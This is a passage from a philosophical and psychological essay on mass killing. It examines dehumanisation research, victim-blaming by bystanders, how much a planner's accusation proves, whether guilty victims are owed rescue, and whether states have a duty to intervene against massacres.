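According to the dehumanisation hypothesis, most people feel inhibited from killing another human being, and seeing the victim as less than human removes the inhibition. The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Harriet Over are among its critics. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) summarise the critics' argument that killers who call their victims vermin often want to humiliate them, and that only a human being can suffer that kind of humiliation. Killers also call their victims criminals and traitors, terms that apply only to people. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, Over (2021) adds that even in the standard examples killers do not treat their victims as they treat nonhuman things, and that they deny their victims some human qualities but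 credit them with others.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, distinguished harm done for gain, without particularly wanting the victim to suffer, from harm that people think the victim deserves. They tested the prediction that dehumanisation would increase only harm for gain, because punishers want a victim who can plan, feel pain and understand why he is suffering. They measured dehumanisation by asking how far the victims could think, feel and have emotions such as love and anger. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relation, and a negative one means that people who saw less humanity in the victims approved more of the harm.

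| What participants considered | Participants | Harm for gain | Harm seen as deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweatshops and animal experiments, or executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers | 187 | Correlation of −0.39 | Correlation of −0.01 |
| Drone strikes, described by the deaths of Iraqi civilians or of ISIS terrorists | 101 | −0.34 for civilians | 0.11 for terrorists, not significant |
| Breaking a stranger's thumb, for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution | 363 | An impersonal description raised willingness from 3.90 to 4.64 | 4.13 and 4.04, no significant change |
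| Imagining harm to a stranger, then rating his humanity | 352 | Ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.91 | No fall |

In the thumb experiment, the humanised stranger was John, aged 29, "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure", while the dehumanised one was only a "man". In a fifth experiment, participants who imagined punishing a stranger with few human qualities attributed more of these qualities to him.

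The thumb experiment is the most direct test of whether dehumanising a person makes people readier to hurt him, but its result is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The impersonal description had an effect when the motive was money and none when it was punishment, but the difference between those effects was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.086). The experiment also concerned breaking one man's thumb in a story, which is very different from killing a population.

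Landry and colleagues reached a different result by measuring dehumanisation differently. Many of the studies they examined showed people a picture of human evolution, from an ancestor on four legs to an upright human, and asked them to place a group on it. They pooled data on 128,022 people and found that such open dehumanisation correlated more strongly with support for violence (0.35) than dislike did (0.16). When they put both in one statistical model, dehumanisation still predicted support for violence (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) and dislike no longer did (0.04).

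The researchers pointed out two weaknesses in the pooled data. Most of the studies measured dislike only as general coldness towards a group, and 97% of the results came from the United States, Britain and Germany. So they surveyed 3,773 more people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India, and asked about stronger feelings such as hatred and disgust. They also ran an experiment on 753 Americans. They concluded that many people mean the insult literally, that it predicts support for violence beyond what dislike explains, and that it can increase that support. They acknowledge that the attitudes they measured do not always predict what people do.

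The two sets of findings can both be right. People may believe that a group can plan, suffer and feel guilt, yet still see it as less than fully human because they think it wicked. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, found something similar. It reports that the propaganda increasingly denied Jews the capacity for human feeling in the years before the Holocaust, but credited them with more power to plan and intend once it had begun. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, Americans who rated illegal immigrants as less evolved mainly cited crime and law-breaking as their reasons.

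In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) said that their critics accepted their findings and objected only to their narrow definition of dehumanization. Over's critics also disputed what the dehumanization hypothesis claims. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accused her of attacking a straw man. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought that she exaggerated the theory but raised much-needed questions.

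Researchers may have mistaken accusations of vice for denials of humanity. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* tested this in six preregistered studies. The studies first reproduced an earlier finding that people want harsher punishments for criminals to whom they attribute fewer human traits. When the researchers then separated the humanity of the traits from their desirability, the traits' undesirability, rather than their lack of humanity, predicted punishment.

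*Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* describes the sociologist Aliza Luft's argument that killers may start to speak of their victims as less than human after the violence has begun, to ease their guilt. Storch (2025), in *Revisiting Dehumanization through the Lens of Ideology*, applies Leader Maynard's framework to the examples that three prominent critics used, and treats dehumanisation as a process that varies between killers and changes over time. This would explain why only some killers appear to recognise their victims as people.

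Bystanders cannot rely on vermin metaphors to warn them of a planned mass killing. A planner can regard the target group as fully human and accuse it of terrible crimes in the language of a prosecutor, as Cleon did with the Mytileneans, whom he never called animals.

### Why onlookers blame victims

Bystanders also have a motive to think that victims are guilty. The social psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people need to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens that belief. Helping the victim restores it, but people who cannot help may instead decide that the victim is not so innocent.

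Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, had 72 women students watch a fellow student who appeared to receive painful electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. The shocks were fake. Some observers could vote to move her to a session in which she would earn money instead, and learnt that the vote had succeeded. Others believed that the shocks would continue, and they rated her character less favourably than those who had rescued her. Observers thought worst of her when she had agreed to go on suffering so that they could receive their course credit.

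Observers do not always think less of an innocent victim. Aderman, Brehm and Katz (1974), in *Empathic Observation of an Innocent Victim*, asked some observers to imagine themselves in the victim's place, and those observers did not think less of her. Lerner's observers also rated how likeable and admirable the woman was, not whether she was guilty of anything, and thinking less of a student in a laboratory is not the same as thinking that a people deserves to die. Still, the bias Lerner found should worry bystanders to a massacre, because those who can do least have the most to gain from believing the accusation. A person who has just concluded that nothing can be done should distrust a growing feeling that the victims brought it on themselves.

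Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino looked for the same kind of blame in public opinion about war. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), they had Americans read an invented news story in which Iran attacks a US aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 military personnel, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the war stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran, in which 20,000 American soldiers are expected to die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by striking Mashhad, its second-largest city. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of Iranian civilians who would die.

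About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground assault. When the expected toll rose to two million, about 48% still preferred the strike. About 67% preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. Almost six in ten said they would approve if the president had ordered the nuclear strike, whichever of the two death tolls they had read about.

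In the survey, a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike also agreed that Iranian civilians bore some responsibility for their own deaths because they had not overthrown their government. A planner might make the same charge against the 400 adults in the imaginary town who took no part in the raid, but the respondents applied it to a whole city, including children. The survey cannot show whether blame led people to support the strike or whether they blamed the victims to feel better about a choice they had made to save American soldiers. Lerner's work suggests that the second is at least possible.

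Later surveys found the same link between approval and blame. Slovic and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous Violence from the War Room to Death Row*, surveyed Democrats and Republicans about nuclear attacks on enemy civilians and about domestic issues such as the death penalty and immigration. People who supported harsh measures in one area tended to support them in the others, to blame those who would suffer, and to think the harm ethical. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, extended the research on nuclear strikes and civilian deaths to Britain, France and Israel and found many people in each country willing to accept such strikes, so this willingness is not peculiar to Americans. The wars in these surveys were invented, and respondents might judge differently if the strike were real and they saw pictures of it on television.

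### What an accusation proves

Suppose a bystander knows nothing about a target group except that a planner has accused it of a terrible crime. How much the accusation should change his mind depends on how often the planner would accuse a guilty group and how often he would accuse an innocent one.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups that powerful enemies would like to be rid of, and 100 of them are guilty as charged. If planners accuse 95% of the guilty groups and 80% of the innocent ones, they will accuse 95 guilty groups and 720 innocent ones. Of the 815 accused groups, 95 are guilty, so the accusation raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 11.7%.

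The accusation is weak evidence of guilt because an innocent group would almost certainly have faced it too. It would raise a bystander's estimate that the group is guilty only from 50% to 54%, or from 90% to 91%. The figure also concerns the group's guilt, not each member's. If three in ten members of a guilty group took part in the crime, as in the imaginary town, the chance that a particular member of an accused group did so is about 3.5%.

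These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often planners accuse innocent groups. But some evidence suggests that accusations follow the accuser's intentions more closely than the victims' conduct. *Democidal Thinking* (Saucier and Akers, 2018) collected statements from the leaders responsible for 20 mass killings, including those in Nazi Germany, Cambodia, the Belgian Congo and Rwanda, as well as the forced removal of the Cherokee. It found talk of internal enemies in at least two-thirds of the cases, and talk of treason, conspiracy and revenge in at least half.

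They then looked at four leaderships that had won power over people against whom they had serious grievances but did not kill them: Nelson Mandela's in South Africa, Lech Wałęsa's in Poland, Corazon Aquino's in the Philippines, and that of George Washington and his fellow patriots after the American Revolution. They found very little of the same rhetoric among these leaders. Washington had called British loyalists pests during the war, but he did not speak of them that way afterwards, when revenge was most likely.

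The comparison is only suggestive, since the researchers chose the cases and one of them made most of the decisions about what counted as a theme. But Mandela had as much reason as most planners of mass killings to accuse his opponents of real crimes. Fierce accusations against a whole group may therefore be better evidence of what a leader intends to do than of what the group has done.

An accusation is more informative when the accuser would be unlikely to make it against an innocent group. The next table still assumes that 10% of groups are guilty and changes only the accuser's habits.

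| Accuser | Guilty groups accused | Innocent groups accused | Probability that an accused group is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner above | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| A less reckless accuser | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| A careful accuser | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| A very cautious accuser | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The very cautious accuser misses half the guilty groups, but his accusations are the most reliable because he hardly ever accuses an innocent one. Real accusers are more like him in some circumstances. A government has less reason to invent a charge when it accuses its own ally or loses something by speaking. An accuser who names people, dates and acts is more likely to be caught making a false charge than one who condemns a people in general.

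Independent investigation helps most. Suppose an inquiry examines all 815 accused groups and upholds 90% of true charges and 10% of false ones. It will uphold the charge against about 86 guilty groups and 72 innocent ones, so the probability that a group is guilty rises to 54% once the charge against it is upheld. Another government's agreement adds no evidence if that government is only repeating what the planner told it.

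Some accusations are true, and a bystander who dismissed them all would make serious mistakes. Mytilene's oligarchs had led a revolt. The Rwandan army warned of armed Tutsi exiles, and a rebel force led by such exiles had invaded the country in 1990. British ministers who accused the Nazi government of exterminating Jews were right. A defender of the planner can fairly object that the 10% starting figure is unfair to him, since people seldom accuse a group at random and there may have been a visible rebellion or massacre.

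In that case the bystander should start from a higher estimate, but the evidence comes from the visible rebellion, and the planner's speech still adds little. The Rwandan example also shows how a true charge against some people can make a false charge against others more believable. The rebel army existed, but the killers murdered farmers and schoolchildren who had never joined it. A planner whose charge is true usually loses little by letting outsiders check it while the accused are still alive. If he refuses for no better reason than haste, his refusal is evidence against him.

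## Do the victims' own wrongs weaken the duty to protect them?

Suppose that outsiders do check the planner's charge and find it true. In the imaginary town, the planner has agreed to spare the 700 inhabitants who took no part in the raid and has listed the 300 who did. To make the case as hard as possible, suppose that each of the 300 murdered someone, that the raid happened ten years ago, that the raiders have long since given up their weapons, and that no court has tried any of them. The planner's soldiers will come to kill them in the morning. A ferryman who knows all this could take them across the river tonight, using some fuel and losing a night's sleep. He would have to do it if they were innocent. Does their guilt release him from that duty?

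### Four answers to the ferryman

A retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, might tell the ferryman to stay in bed. Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, explain why this advice is tempting. Retributivists usually treat a murderer's suffering under a just punishment as no loss at all, rather than as a bad thing that justice outweighs. If they are right, and the raiders deserve death, the prospect of their deaths gives the ferryman no reason to get up. Malcai and Segev find strong arguments on both sides. One argument against this view is that babies have done nothing to deserve anything, yet their happiness plainly matters, so desert cannot be the only thing that makes happiness valuable. Most retributivists who write about criminal law also say that they weigh desert against other goods. Michael Moore, a prominent retributivist,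 denies that they are "monomaniacal" about it.

A retributivist who insists on fair process should want the ferryman to go. Kant demanded the execution of the last murderer on the island, but he held that only a court could impose that penalty. Benbaji and Statman (2021), in *Against Moral Taint*, cite a much older version of this rule. Under biblical law a killer could flee to a city of refuge, where his victim's family could not take revenge "until he stand before the congregation in judgment". The ferryman should therefore carry the raiders over and let a court try them on the other side. There may be no court there willing to take the case, but a court can still try them in ten years if they are alive, and no court can remedy a wrongful killing.

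Someone who thinks in terms of forfeiture will ask which rights the raiders have lost. Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, imagines Eli, who committed a murder long ago, escaped prosecution and now leads an ordinary life. A mugger attacks him and will kill him unless Gila, who knows about the murder, steps in. Brownlee holds that Eli's guilt is irrelevant to whether Gila must save him, because he has not lost all his rights and keeps his right to help when he is in dire need.

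Franco knows nothing of Eli's past, which makes the case easier than the ferryman's. If Franco were the son of the man Eli murdered, some people would hesitate to defend Eli. McMahan's theory supports their hesitation, since it rules out defending someone against a death he deserves. But this conclusion concerns defensive force. If Gila has to shoot Franco, she needs a justification for harming him, and Eli's guilt may affect whether she has one. The ferryman harms nobody by crossing a river. So someone could doubt whether the ferryman may shoot the planner's soldiers and still think he must make the crossing.

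Defenders of equal human dignity believe that every person has the same basic claim to respect, whatever he has done. One objection is that a murderer seems to have given up any claim to equal treatment with the people he murdered. The philosopher Avishai Margalit, whom Brownlee quotes, argues that even the worst criminal deserves respect because he may come to reject his past and live differently, however slight that possibility is. If Margalit is right, the planner does the raiders a particular wrong by taking away the time in which they might repent. His argument is less persuasive for a raider who has had ten years to reflect and has boasted throughout. Margalit would reply that even this raider could still change, though he probably won't.

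A consequentialist who counts only wellbeing would say that the ferryman must go. If each of the 300 raiders has 30 good years ahead, they stand to lose 9,000 years of life, and he stands to lose one night. But some consequentialists also give weight to desert. Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, starts from the claim that, other things being equal, it is good in itself for people to get what they deserve. Malcai and Segev report that Richard Arneson thinks a benefit matters more the more the person deserves it. Suppose that a year of a murderer's life counts for only a tenth as much as a year of an innocent person's. The 9,000 years then count as 900, and the ferryman still has to go. When a rescuer has so little to lose, the victims' guilt makes no difference unless it reduces the value of their lives to almost nothing.

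On some theories of desert, a wrongdoer's death can make the world better. Forcehimes (2017), in *Weighing Unjust Lives*, examines one, based on Kagan's work, in which each person deserves a certain total of wellbeing over his whole life. More wellbeing makes the world better until he reaches that total, and worse afterwards. A murderer who has had ten comfortable years may already have passed it, in which case his death would be an improvement. Forcehimes objects that the same would be true of people who were merely lucky. He imagines an army that could bomb an arms store for a small military gain, killing 1,000 completely virtuous civilians who have been so fortunate that they have already had more happiness than they deserve. On this theory, their deaths would be good, which is a strong reason to reject it. This is no objection to Arneson's view, on which a benefit to a guilty person counts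 for less but never as a loss.

### What a wrongdoer loses

Planners of mass killings often talk as if a criminal had lost every right. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raised two difficulties for the view that an attacker forfeits his right to life. Its defenders must explain why he regains the right as soon as he stops attacking, and why doctors may not take his organs to save other patients.

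Many forfeiture theorists answer that the attacker loses something much smaller. Ferzan (2016) argues in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* that he keeps his right to life and loses only his claim against injuries that the defender knows will prevent his culpable attack. He therefore keeps his claim against having his organs taken, or being shot after he has dropped his knife, because neither would prevent an attack. Ferzan also holds that necessity and proportion help determine what an attacker loses. An attacker keeps his right not to be shot if a shove would stop him, and a pickpocket keeps his right to life even if shooting him is the only way to save the wallet.

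Joseph and Pummer (2023) conclude in *Rescue and Necessity* that a person loses his rights only against harm meant to prevent threats that he is responsible for or intends. In their example, Albert is trying to cut off Betty's arm while a runaway trolley, unconnected to him, is about to cut off her legs. She can press a button that stops Albert by severing his finger, but then she will lose her legs. Or she can press a button that severs his whole arm and, separately, moves her out of the trolley's way. They think she may press only the button that severs his finger.

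The raiders are not threatening anyone, so killing them would prevent no harm. The planner may reply that criminals also forfeit the right not to be punished, and many philosophers agree. But a person who forfeits his protection against lawful punishment does not thereby forfeit his protection against anyone with a grievance who wants to kill him. The reply also concerns what people may do to the raiders, while the ferryman's question is whether he may leave them where they are.

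### Must a victim rescue her attacker?

The philosopher Jonathan Quong believes that even the victim of an attack can owe her attacker a rescue. In one of his cases, Albert ends up in a lake while attacking Betty and will die without her help. She could pull him out without too great a burden, and he would pose no further threat to her. Quong says she must do it. He thinks everyone, including murderers in a burning prison, has a right to be saved from serious harm when the burden on the rescuer is moderate, and that no one can forfeit this right because the rescuer gives up little and the person in danger gains a great deal.

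Quong also uses this right to explain why defensive harm must be necessary. If Albert attacks Betty at a party and she could escape by going home, she wrongs him by killing him, because she fails to rescue him from her own defensive force.

Cécile Fabre agrees that Betty must pull Albert out of the lake, and must call an ambulance if she has shot him and he is bleeding to death. But Fabre rejects Quong's explanation of necessity. She argues that killing a man is different from failing to rescue him. Quong also seems to say both that Albert has forfeited his right not to be killed and that he still has it, in the form of a right to rescue.

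Fabre's other objection is that many attacks happen in stages. If Albert holds a knife to Betty's throat, he decides at every moment whether to go on, so he cannot demand that she kick him and run instead of killing him. Fabre concludes that Betty would not wrong him by killing him, though she leaves open whether Betty would be justified overall. She knows of no other account of necessity that supports this conclusion.

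Joseph and Pummer think Quong leaves the attacker with too weak a right. In their trolley case, Betty may save her own legs rather than save the arm of Albert, her attacker, from some other danger, but she may not destroy his arm to save her legs. Albert must therefore keep a stronger right than a right to be rescued. But they agree with Quong and Fabre that he keeps at least a right to be rescued. If Betty must rescue a man who has just tried to kill her, crimes the raiders committed against other people ten years ago can hardly release the ferryman, whom they never harmed, from a duty to protect them.

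Fabre thinks a person's fault can reduce what others must bear for him. In her example, Albert recklessly swims out into a stormy sea although Betty has urged him not to. She can save him at some burden to herself, or at slightly less burden by hurting him slightly more. Fabre thinks Betty may choose the second way because Albert's choice was foolish. Planners make a similar point when they say their victims brought it on themselves. If the planners are right, the ferryman might owe the raiders less than he would owe other people.

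Albert's case is different because the sea did not choose to drown him. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that he will kill the child unless they pay, and that it is therefore up to them whether the child dies. Perhaps the parents ought to pay, but the kidnapper cannot claim that they owe him the money, because he is the one who would carry out the threat. The planner makes the same move when he tells the raiders that they have brought death on themselves. They did a terrible thing and may have expected revenge, but he is the one deciding to kill them.

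### When the boat is too small

When rescuers cannot save everyone, they should ordinarily give people equal chances, but Eskens (2023), in *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, describes an exception. Beth ties Anne to a trolley track to kill her, then runs away and gets stuck on another track in front of another trolley. Claire can free only one of them. She should free Anne, because Beth wrongly caused Anne's danger and is also to blame for her own. McMahan's account of liability relies on the same principle, that when someone must suffer harm, it should be the person who wrongly made the choice necessary.

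In a mass killing, the planner is the person whose wrong forces rescuers to choose whom to save first. Suppose his boat and the raiders' boat both overturn while he is chasing them. The ferryman should pull out the raiders first, then the planner if he can do it safely. The raiders' crime does not count against them here, because it did not force the ferryman to choose.

It is harder to say whether guilt for an unrelated wrong should count. Øverland (2011), in *Moral taint*, imagines two people drowning: one has just murdered an innocent person and will not kill again, and the other is a stranger to both murderer and victim. Øverland argues that a rescuer who can save only one should not flip a coin, because a person's guilt for recent or prospective harm should carry over into other emergencies. The word "recent" leaves it unclear whether a raid ten years ago would count.

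Many people will share his intuition, but some of the cases that seem to support it do not. In an example Forcehimes adapts from Kagan, Andy, angry about missing a promotion, leaves the gas on at his factory. The explosion injures both him and Becky, and there is medicine for only one. Almost anyone would give it to Becky, but McMahan's principle already explains why, because Andy caused the explosion. Forcehimes's own example of a war with a single death is a better test. A stray mortar kills one soldier, and her death seems worse if she was fighting for the country under attack than if she was fighting for the aggressor.

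Forcehimes thinks we should resist this reaction. He argues that we come to believe guilt makes a death less bad in itself because favouring the innocent encourages good behaviour. He adds that if the wicked deserved less happiness, a besieging army would have a reason to hand out pamphlets teaching a city's miserable inhabitants to be vicious, because their misery would then be no more than they deserved. The pamphlet objection works against theories on which each person deserves a fixed total of happiness. Someone who gives less weight to a guilty person's life can avoid it, because making people vicious would only reduce the weight of whatever happiness they had. The explanation from incentives also doesn't fit the ferryman's case very well, since hardly anyone decides whether to join a raid by thinking about who will get a seat on a boat ten years later.

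Benbaji and Statman, who criticise Øverland, also consider the worry that a rescuer who may leave a man to drown because he is a murderer seems to be punishing him. One reply is that only the state may punish, though private people may still consider guilt when they cannot save everyone. They doubt that Øverland can use this reply, since he does not say he accepts it, and McMahan, whose views are close to his, thinks individuals may sometimes punish. A simpler answer is that punishment is optional, while a rescuer who cannot save everyone has to leave someone behind.

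Even if unrelated guilt counts, it may not count for much. The next table compares four ways of counting it when a ferryman must choose between saving one innocent person and saving some of the raiders. It assumes that, guilt aside, he should save the larger number.

| How he counts a past crime | One raider | Three raiders | Four raiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Equal chances | Saves the raiders | Saves the raiders |
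| Only to break ties | Saves the innocent person | Saves the raiders | Saves the raiders |
| A raider's life counts 0.3 | Saves the innocent person | Saves the innocent person (1 against 0.9) | Saves the raiders (1.2 against 1) |
| An innocent person always comes first | Saves the innocent person | Saves the innocent person | Saves the innocent person |

Cases of self-defence give some support to the rule that an innocent person always comes first. Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, holds that, at least as a first approximation, it is better for the victim of an attack to live even if she must kill a whole army of villainous attackers. But each member of that army is trying to kill her, and so has lost his right against the force that stops him. The raiders are not trying to kill anyone, so there is no similar reason to ignore how many of them there are. Using innocence only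 to break ties is the easiest rule to defend, since it fits Øverland's case without letting 300 people die for the sake of one. Those who give a guilty life less weight would have to justify how much less.

The ferryman will also rarely know who is guilty. When the only evidence was a reckless planner's accusation, the chance that a particular member of the accused group had taken part in the crime was about 3.5%. Someone who counts a guilty life as 0.3 of an innocent one should count an accused person's life as 0.035 × 0.3 + 0.965 × 1, or about 0.98. This is so close to 1 that he might as well ignore the accusation.

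### Mixed groups and groups still doing harm

If the planner goes back to his original plan and marks all 1,000 inhabitants for death, most of those in danger are innocent. The ferryman would have to save those 700 even if the raiders' lives counted for nothing. He would be released from that duty only if the raiders' survival were a large evil in itself. If saving an innocent person counts as 1, saving each raider would have to count as about −2.33 for the total to fall to zero. The planner can hardly justify killing the innocent by pointing out that some murderers would otherwise escape with them, though that is a fair objection to the rescue.

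If the raiders are still raiding, however, they are liable to the force needed to stop them, and some philosophers think their guilt affects how much force is permissible. Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense*, suspect that McMahan's view of proportionate force makes more sense if it depends partly on what the attacker deserves, although McMahan rejects that basis for self-defence. Ferzan (2018), in *Defense and Desert*, argues that reasons of desert and defence can add up. If they are right, a defender may sometimes do more harm to a guilty attacker than to one who is less to blame. Neither suggestion supports killing raiders who have already been captured, because the raid is over and there is no longer a defensive reason for desert to add to.

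A bystander can oppose both the raids and the killing. If a neighbouring state stations troops between the town and the village, it protects the villagers from the raiders and the raiders from the planner. The ferryman should tell the raiders to leave their weapons on the bank, since otherwise he may be carrying them to their next raid. If they refuse, he may leave without them. He would then be refusing them because of what they are about to do, so he would have to take them if they changed their minds.

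Some raiders may honestly believe that they are defending themselves. Fabre is inclined to think that a victim must give up more to spare a mistaken attacker than a malicious one. In one of her cases, a man will attack Betty at a party because he mistakes her for her violent twin, and there is no time to correct him. If Betty knows this, she wrongs him by going to the party and killing him when he attacks. She would not wrong a malicious attacker by doing the same. A bystander who knows that the raids began with a false rumour should similarly try harder to correct the rumour before anyone uses force.

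### Acting for the killers' sake

Brownlee argues that another reason to stop a killing is that it would be bad for the killers. She starts from the philosopher Philippa Foot's point about Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered people for years without being caught. Some people must have unknowingly made this possible, but nobody would say that they had benefited the Wests. Brownlee infers that doing evil damages a person's own life, so an attacker needs help even if he is entirely to blame. Suppose Bo attacks Ali, who could stop him without seriously injuring him but lets him kill her because she wants to die. Brownlee thinks that Ali wrongs Bo.

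Brownlee believes that someone who can stop an unjustified killing without disabling or killing the attacker has a duty to do so for the attacker's sake, unless stronger reasons outweigh it. If only disabling or lethal force will work, she considers it acceptable but not required, because it would be too demanding to make people become killers for an attacker's benefit, and because neither killing him nor letting him kill serves his interests well. Many readers will find it odd to call killing a man a way of helping him. Brownlee compares it to mercy killing, but the attacker, unlike someone who asks for a mercy killing, does not want to die.

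McMahan argues that sparing someone from becoming a murderer is a weak reason to act. He asks whether we should stop one person from pushing another off a cliff, or stop someone from accidentally walking off it and also save someone else's leg. He thinks it would be perverse to prevent the murder instead of preventing the accident and saving the leg. Brownlee answers with the rape of an unconscious woman who never finds out about it and suffers no conscious harm. She is certain that we should prevent the rape rather than save a stranger from losing a leg. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only conscious suffering matters. It is weaker evidence that the attacker's good matters, because the wrong done to the woman could explain the judgment on its own. Brownlee says she has at least reached a draw.

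She extends the argument to wars and humanitarian intervention. Citizens have a strong interest in their country not committing atrocities that would make them complicit, so an outside state that stops one may be helping them too. She thinks, though, that more lives must be at risk to justify intervening for the aggressors' sake than for the victims'. Soldiers also have an interest in what they are made to do. The crew of the first galley to Mytilene rowed slowly, and the second galley spared Paches' men from killing thousands of people who had surrendered.

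None of this will persuade someone who thinks the planner's soldiers are carrying out a just sentence, because on that view the soldiers are doing nothing wrong. Brownlee's argument matters more to someone who believes that the raiders deserve to die but that the planner has no right to kill them. Such a person may feel no sympathy for the raiders and still want to spare a young conscript from shooting unarmed people.

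## Is stopping a mass killing a duty or only a permission?

The ferryman had a duty to make the crossing because he lost only a night's sleep and hurt nobody. But stopping the planner's soldiers by force would probably kill some of the rescuers and some people who had nothing to do with the plan. Many philosophers who write about war think that a state may sometimes send its army to stop a massacre abroad, but they disagree about whether a state that could do this acts wrongly if it doesn't.

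### Arguments for a duty

In a 1972 article on famine, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if he walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes would get muddy. He concluded that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it, however far away the victim is. By this principle, a bystander who can prevent a massacre at no significant sacrifice must do so. This covers the ferryman but not an army, since soldiers' lives are a significant sacrifice. Singer preferred a stronger principle, that we must help unless we would sacrifice something of comparable importance. That principle seems to require a soldier to die if he can save ten strangers, and many people reject it for that reason.

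Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that a right is worth little unless other people must protect those who hold it. If the people of a town have a right to life, somebody has to protect them from whoever is planning to kill them. But Shue limited this duty. Steinhoff (2016), in *Is There a Duty to Militarily Intervene to Stop a Genocide?*, quotes him as calling it "a degrading inequality" to make one person give up his basic rights so that another can enjoy hers. Life is a basic right if anything is, so Shue's argument supports a duty to fund protection better than a duty to die providing it.

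Kok-Chor Tan and James Pattison argue that if states are permitted to intervene, there is also a duty to do so. States normally may not send troops into one another's territory. Tan argues that when a government's crimes are grave enough to lift that ban, they are grave enough to oblige other states to end them. Pattison calls the duty "a logical corollary" of the right to intervene. He adds that without such a duty, states did nothing wrong by failing to tackle the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Steinhoff replies that a state can refuse to send troops and still try other means, so condemning total inaction does not commit anyone to a duty to fight. That is a fair reply as long as other means have some chance of working. Where only force would work, Steinhoff says that a state may still stay out if too many of its soldiers would die.

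Kieran Oberman starts from what a state owes its own citizens:

1. An armed rescue costs the citizens of the rescuing state money and soldiers' lives.
2. A state may not impose a humanitarian cost on its citizens unless they are already bound to bear it. Oberman calls this the Cost Principle.
3. So a state may carry out an armed rescue only if its citizens are bound to bear the cost.
4. If they are bound to bear the cost, the state must carry out the rescue.

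If he is right, no realistic war of rescue is optional. A state either must fight it or must not.

Steinhoff objects to the Cost Principle using an example of a bomber pilot much like McMahan's. The pilot may be justified in imposing a cost on the civilians near his target, but they have no duty to accept it. Oberman could answer that his principle limits what a state may do to its own citizens. A state uses people when it taxes or conscripts them, and many philosophers think this is harder to justify than harming people without using them, as the pilot does. Steinhoff could still reasonably ask why citizens should have stronger protection against a tax than foreigners have against a bomb.

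*Bringing the myth to life* accepts the principle but still looks for wars that are permitted and not required. Suppose citizens are bound to give at most 1% of their income to armed rescues. If two wars would each cost 0.7%, either one falls within the limit but both together exceed it, so the state cannot have a duty to fight both. In a second case, a war might cost 0.5% or 3%, and nobody can tell in advance which. In a third, a war would cost 2%, but volunteers might cover the excess if the state made the effort to recruit them. The paper does not treat any of these cases as conclusive, and in the first the state arguably must still fight one of the two wars.

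Cécile Fabre thinks that a victim must pull her attacker out of a lake, and also that people sometimes have a duty to kill in defence of others. Brownlee cites Fabre's 2007 paper on these "mandatory rescue killings". In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Fabre assumes that people must protect the victims of mass atrocities and asks what that duty involves. She accepts that unarmed peacekeepers can shield people in some places and report what they see, but thinks it too optimistic to rely on them alone in conflicts like those in Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan. In such cases, she thinks, people must authorise force and provide the means for it, unless this would require excessive sacrifice.

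Fabre adds a duty to prepare. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning child, but he was wrong not to learn if he could have foreseen the emergency and learned easily. Likewise, people who can foresee a massacre must keep the means to stop it, which she thinks can include a standing army. They must accept greater burdens if their government has wrongly sold arms to a dictator known for atrocities, because they would be repairing a harm they helped to cause.

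Pattison makes a broader claim of this kind, following the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who holds that people in general are implicated in a global order that produces humanitarian crises. Steinhoff doubts that this order harms the poor and denies that citizens are automatically responsible for what their states do. Fabre's arms seller is a better example because the harm is easy to trace. But she also includes citizens who merely failed to oppose the sale, and Steinhoff would probably object to that.

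### The pursuer

Jewish law has long recognised a duty to rescue. Leviticus 19:16 forbids standing idly by a neighbour's blood. The twelfth-century jurist Maimonides understood this to mean that anyone who can save a person from drowning, robbers or wild animals must do it himself or hire others to do it. He also set out the Talmud's rule of the pursuer, or *rodef*. If one person is chasing another to kill him, every Jew must save the person being chased, even by killing the pursuer if nothing less will stop him. Anyone who kills a pursuer when he could have stopped him by lesser means has committed murder.

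Maimonides applied the rule even to a pursuer who is a minor. A small child cannot deserve death, so the rule must depend on the threat and not on guilt. It therefore does not justify killing people for old crimes. The planner's soldiers are the pursuers here, because the raiders gave up their weapons ten years ago and are no longer pursuing anyone.

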